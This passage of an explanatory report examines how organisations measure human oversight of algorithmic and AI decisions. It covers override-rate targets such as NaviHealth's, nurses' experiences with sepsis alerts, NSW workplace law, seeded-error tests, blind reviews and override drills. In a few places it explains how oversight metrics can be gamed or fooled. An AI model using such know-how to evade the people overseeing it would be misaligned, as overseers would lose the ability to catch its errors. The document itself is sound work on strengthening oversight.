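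Even a complete record of reversals wouldn't show whether people had been heard. An office could save money by automatically granting every appeal that involves a small sum. An applicant would then get her benefit without anyone reading her letter. Another applicant might lose her appeal after an official had listened to her, checked her documents and explained which rule she didn't meet. The reversal rate counts only the first appeal as a success, although on Waldron's and Forst's accounts the second applicant received more respect.

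## What happens when override figures become targets, and what could be measured instead?

NaviHealth, a company owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth, uses an algorithm to predict how many days an older patient will need in a nursing home. In 2022, it set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, found both figures in internal documents. Former case managers told the reporters that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One former case manager, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

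UnitedHealth denies that NaviHealth uses the tool to refuse care or gives staff an incentive to do so. It says doctors make the coverage decisions and the target is one of several performance measures. The documents show that the target existed, but the account of how managers enforced it comes from three former employees.

The target limits total days, not the number of overrides. If the algorithm predicts a total of 100 days for ten patients, they can stay 101. A case manager who wants five extra days for one patient needs the others to leave four days early in total. She could depart from the prediction in every case and still meet the target, as long as the longer and shorter stays cancelled out.

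### How targets change behaviour

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. An override ratio is useful partly because reviewers usually have no reason to aim for a particular number, but they do have a reason once the ratio becomes a target.

A ceiling on the override rate discourages justified overrides. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and management allows staff to override at most 5% of the outputs. Even a reviewer who spotted every error would have to let 50 through.

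A minimum override rate can force reviewers to override correct outputs. If the machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, a perfect reviewer overrides 1%. To reach a 5% minimum, she also has to override 40 correct outputs. For yes-or-no decisions, that lowers final accuracy from 100% to 96%, below the 99% the machine would achieve alone.

Reviewers can meet a minimum review time by waiting. If the software requires each file to stay open for 60 seconds, a reviewer can open ten files at once, wait a minute and approve them all. The log will show 60 seconds per file, although she had an average of only six seconds for each.

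A speed target rewards people for acting before they understand the situation. In the simulator study by Li and colleagues, drivers with less time reacted faster but took longer overall. A company can also meet the target by measuring from a later point, such as the warning instead of the machine's error.

Productivity targets can limit overrides even when they don't refer to them. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to accept a recommendation and ten to override it. She can finish 300 cases in an eight-hour day only if she overrides no more than 20, or just under 7%. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that productivity targets and time pressure make routine acceptance rational. NaviHealth is a documented case of a limit on departures from an algorithm. The effects of floors and minimum review times described here are predictions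 based on the incentives.

### Penalties and permissions

Staff may avoid overrides even without a numerical target. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a 2023 Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center. An alert indicated that her patient had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She thought the software had not accounted for his leukaemia, but she said overriding it required a doctor's approval and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew blood, and the test was negative.

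The hospital disputes her account of the rules, saying that the protocol is recommended rather than required and that nurses face discipline only for overrides that blatantly violate standards of care. The negative test doesn't settle whether the alert was reasonable, because a useful warning about a dangerous condition will sometimes be wrong. But if nurses believe they could be punished, they may comply with alerts they think are mistaken, whatever the written policy is.

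In another case, which Scientific American reported in February 2026, a charge nurse told a nurse named Hart to give a patient intravenous fluids because of an AI sepsis alert. Hart refused because he had seen the patient's dialysis catheter and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a different treatment. A log that recorded only the doctor's order would omit Hart's part in the override.

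In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of these, 17% said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 34% needed permission and 31% weren't allowed to. Nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may not apply to nurses generally. Still, a low override ratio among the nurses who lacked permission would be weak evidence that they agreed with the software.

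Some organisations restrict overrides openly. OC Probation's *Custody Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (2022), a policy on detention in Orange County, California, instructs deputy probation officers to trust the tool's outcome and take questions to a supervisor. Only supervisors and senior managers can override the outcome. This may make decisions more consistent, but it also fixes the deputies' override ratio at zero.

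### Is there a healthy override rate?

ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, suggests that where some disagreement is expected, an override rate consistently below 5% may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It cites no evidence for the 5% threshold and acknowledges that the AI may just be very accurate.

The warning is sometimes right. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of its permission requests, and when Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a test, few testers noticed it. But the threshold can't distinguish between the two hypothetical reviewers who each overrode 5% of a machine's outputs, even though one caught 80 errors and the other caught 5.

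Small caseloads also produce false alarms. If a reviewer's underlying override rate is 8% and she handles 50 cases a month, chance alone will put her below a 5% threshold, with two overrides or fewer, in about 23% of months.

Other guidance sets a maximum instead, such as the 10% limit in the manual for the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory. An agency that applied both rules would expect its officers to override the tool in 5% to 10% of cases, regardless of how often it was wrong. ThinkTech's suggestion to compare the rate with an early baseline is better, because it at least uses the organisation's own cases. But a fall from the baseline could also mean that the machine has improved.

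Under another threshold in compliance guidance, reviews shorter than 60 seconds count as suspicious. The right review time depends on the task, how common errors are and how much harm they do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows the calculation in an experiment with an AI model that checked AI-written drafts. Checking every line took nine lookups at a stated 3 minutes each, or 27 minutes. Each missed error meant a loss of 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 ÷ 600) contained an error.

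If 1% of drafts contained an error, a full check would take 27 minutes to prevent an average loss of 6 minutes. Partial checks can make sense at intermediate error rates. In the experiment, one lookup caught 32% of the seeded errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. These results come from one AI model and don't directly show how people would perform, but the same comparison of checking time with expected loss applies to human reviewers. A 60-second minimum could be far too short for one office and longer than necessary for another.

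Thresholds like these can justify a closer look. But being above one isn't evidence that a reviewer is doing well, so organisations shouldn't use them as pass marks.

### Override logs as surveillance

A log used to check whether humans are supervising a machine also records each person's work throughout the day. NaviHealth's performance data covered how many patients case managers handled per day, how many they spoke to in person and how they did against the 1% target each month. According to Ross and Herman, case managers also had to log every conversation for managers to audit.

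In February 2026, New South Wales became the first Australian state or territory to regulate such systems in its workplace safety law, according to the law firm McCabes in *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from Digital Work Systems* (2026). NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a digital work system as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. Businesses must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of these systems doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk.

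Section 21A adds a duty to consider whether allocating work through such a system creates any of four risks:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking workers' performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination.

This is the text the lower house passed. NSW Parliament records that the upper house then amended the bill, but McCabes's summary, written after the final vote, lists the same four risks.

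An insurer whose software assigns claims to reviewers and times their decisions would probably have to consider the risks from metrics and surveillance. The law doesn't ban individual logs or specify how much monitoring is unreasonable. Section 21A concerns how work is allocated, so a log that isn't used to allocate work might fall only under the general safety duty.

Most of the law may not be in force yet. In June 2026, SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* listed both the main duties and a new power for union officials as awaiting a start date. The power would let officials require an employer's help in inspecting a digital work system when they suspect a breach. In July, however, the law firm LegalVision wrote in *WHS And OHS Regulatory Update* (2026) that officials now had expanded inspection powers.

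Chirgwin ties the Human Authority Index's item on fair monitoring to the law. An organisation could therefore lose points for the way it collects data on its workers' authority.

Collecting no individual data would also be a problem, because a reviewer who catches almost nothing can go unnoticed in an average. A reasonable compromise is to show each person their own results, give managers the team's figures and keep individual test results out of decisions on pay and discipline. Staff should know what the system records, who can see it and when the organisation will delete it.

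### Seeded errors

A seeded error test measures directly whether people catch the machine's mistakes. A benefits office could run one as follows:

1. Staff who don't review cases collect real errors that the machine has made and build new cases around them.
2. An experienced colleague confirms that each output is wrong and that a careful reviewer could tell from the file.
3. The software adds the cases to the normal queue at random times.
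4. After the reviewer decides, the software holds the case back so that nothing happens to a real applicant.
5. The office records whether she overrode the output, how long she took and what she changed.
6. She learns the result soon afterwards.

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 85% for her underlying catch rate on such errors. If a colleague catches 17 of 20, chance could easily explain the difference, so ranking the two on this test would be unfair.

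The office learns more about its oversight from a team's pooled test result than from any individual score. If ten reviewers each get 20 seeded errors and together catch 140 of the 200, the interval shrinks to about 63% to 76%. It should be somewhat wider, because decisions by the same person aren't independent.

The test also has to include correct outputs, or a reviewer who rejects everything will score 100%. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If 50 of 1,000 real ratings were wrong and the experts performed the same way, they would object to 22 wrong ratings and 95 correct ones. Their objection rate of 11.7% would exceed a 5% minimum, but about four in five objections would be mistaken.

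The experts rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI's output was wrong. An office that asks reviewers whether a case looks suspicious may therefore get a higher catch rate than one that counts actual overrides. Only the rate based on overrides shows how many errors the reviewers would have stopped.

A catch rate depends on how hard the errors are to spot. In the EduPanel test, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were 2 points off, 41% of those 3 points off and 55% of those 4 points off. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that almost every AI system it tested also caught more of the blatant errors planted in scientific papers. An organisation could raise its catch rate by planting easier errors, so it should report results separately for each level of difficulty.

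Planting useful errors takes work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors, ten in each paper. The first set was so basic that the AI models scored at or near the maximum. Making harder errors required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their key measure. A benefits office could remove a document from a file instead of only changing a number, because real errors often involve missing information.

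Reviewers may recognise seeded test cases by an odd file number or an implausible name. The office can check by asking them afterwards which cases they thought were tests. If they identify the seeded cases much better than chance, the catch rate is probably inflated.

Reviewers may also become more careful because they know tests exist. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common. If real errors occur in 0.5% of cases and the office plants errors in another 5%, reviewers meet errors about eleven times as often as they would without the tests. That may be a good way to keep them alert, but the office can't assume the catch rate will stay the same if it stops testing.

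Seeded cases can cause harm if they leave the office. A false prescription might reach a pharmacy, or a false refusal might reach an applicant. If reviewers caught 70% of 20 seeded errors and the software failed to hold back the rest, six wrong outputs would go out. The office should test that safeguard before seeding any cases, keep a list of them and account for every one at the end of the day. It should also use fictional people, since a wrong entry in a real patient's file could mislead the next doctor.

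Catching the error can cause harm as well. A reviewer who spots a false result planted as a test might phone the patient or call in a colleague. Someone on duty therefore needs to know which cases are tests and be able to tell the reviewer immediately.

### Checking accepted cases blind

A second review of accepted cases looks for real errors instead of planted ones. The office gives another reviewer a random sample of cases to decide without seeing the machine's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, and a third person settles disagreements. The sample should include some overridden cases so that the second reviewer can't assume the first accepted every recommendation.

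Suppose reviewers accept 950 of 1,000 recommendations and override 50. A review of all 50 overrides finds that 30 were right. A blind review of 190 accepted cases finds 8 errors, which suggests about 40 errors among all 950. Reviewers therefore caught about 30 of 70 errors, or 43%. The 95% Wilson interval for 8 in 190 runs from 2.1% to 8.1%, so reviewers may have missed between 20 and 77 errors, which would put the catch rate between 28% and 60%.

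This method uses the machine's real errors, and nobody can spot a test in the queue. But it takes a lot of staff time, and two reviewers with the same training may miss the same errors. Seeded errors can reveal what both reviewers miss because the office knows the answer in advance. The office also has to reopen the 8 cases, since real people received those decisions.

### Override drills

Seeded errors and blind reviews test judgement, while a drill tests whether people can carry out an override from start to finish. For example, a company could run an AI agent on a copy of its files and have it start deleting the wrong folder at a random moment. Observers would record when the error begins, when the supervisor notices, when she presses stop, when the agent takes its last action and when she has restored the files.

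The drill should include getting any permission the person needs to override the system. In Orange County, a senior manager has to contact the on-duty supervising officer before overriding the tool and approving a booking. If that takes 40 minutes at night, the time to override should include those 40 minutes. A drill with permission granted in advance would test only the override control itself.

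A drill held the day after training will probably give better results than one held after months without an incident. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. ThinkTech suggests switching the AI off once a quarter and having staff handle the full workload, which shows whether they could take over for longer than a few minutes.

A few successful drills are limited evidence. If 20 in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. Drills also need a safe way to end, such as a code word for stopping, in case a real emergency begins during one.

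### Judging a random sample against outcomes

For some decisions, nobody knows the right answer until later. An organisation can take a random sample of these decisions on the day they are made and save the machine's output, the reviewer's own view, the final decision and the information available. It should also choose in advance which outcome to check and when to check it. If it picks cases after something has gone wrong, it will mostly find errors that ended badly.

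An insurer could compare hospital readmissions after nursing-home stays to test whether case managers' objections to discharge dates are informative. Suppose 30% of patients who left over a case manager's objection were back in hospital within a month, compared with 10% of those whose discharge date the case manager accepted. The objections would then contain information about risk. The difference wouldn't prove that a longer stay would have helped, because the patients who prompted objections were probably sicker to begin with.

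The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Final RAI Validation Report* (2025) tests a detention risk tool's predictions separately for 2,258 cases in which probation officers requested an override and 3,339 in which they didn't. If the predictions are less accurate in cases with a request, officers may be recognising where the tool fails. But an override can also change the outcome, since a detained person can't miss a court date.

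### A minimum report

An organisation that publishes override figures should report at least seven things. The examples below extend the case of the office with 1,000 recommendations:

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which acts count, and who may perform them | Rejections and edits that change the decision, by any reviewer |
| Denominator | The occasions when an override could have happened | 1,000 recommendations, all opened before taking effect |
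| Starting event | What starts the clock | The software delivers its recommendation |
| Distribution of times | The median, the slow cases and the errors nobody overrode | Median 3 hours; 5% took over 2 days; about 40 errors never overridden |
| Failed overrides | Attempts that came too late, had no effect or didn't last | 4 of 50: a manager reversed 3, and 1 came after the refusal letter |
| Correctness | Right and false overrides, missed errors, the method and the uncertainty | 30 right, 20 false; 20 to 77 errors missed, from a blind sample of 190 |
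| Recovery | The acceptable condition, the time taken and any lasting harm | Benefit paid 6 days after the late override; a bank charge remains |

The office also has to report any change in these definitions from one year to the next.

Any of these figures could become a target. If the office rewarded only a high catch rate, reviewers could reach 100% by rejecting every recommendation, so the office would also have to report false overrides. If it rewarded a low number of failed overrides, staff might stop attempting difficult overrides. Keeping the figures out of bonuses and individual performance goals gives people less reason to change what they record.
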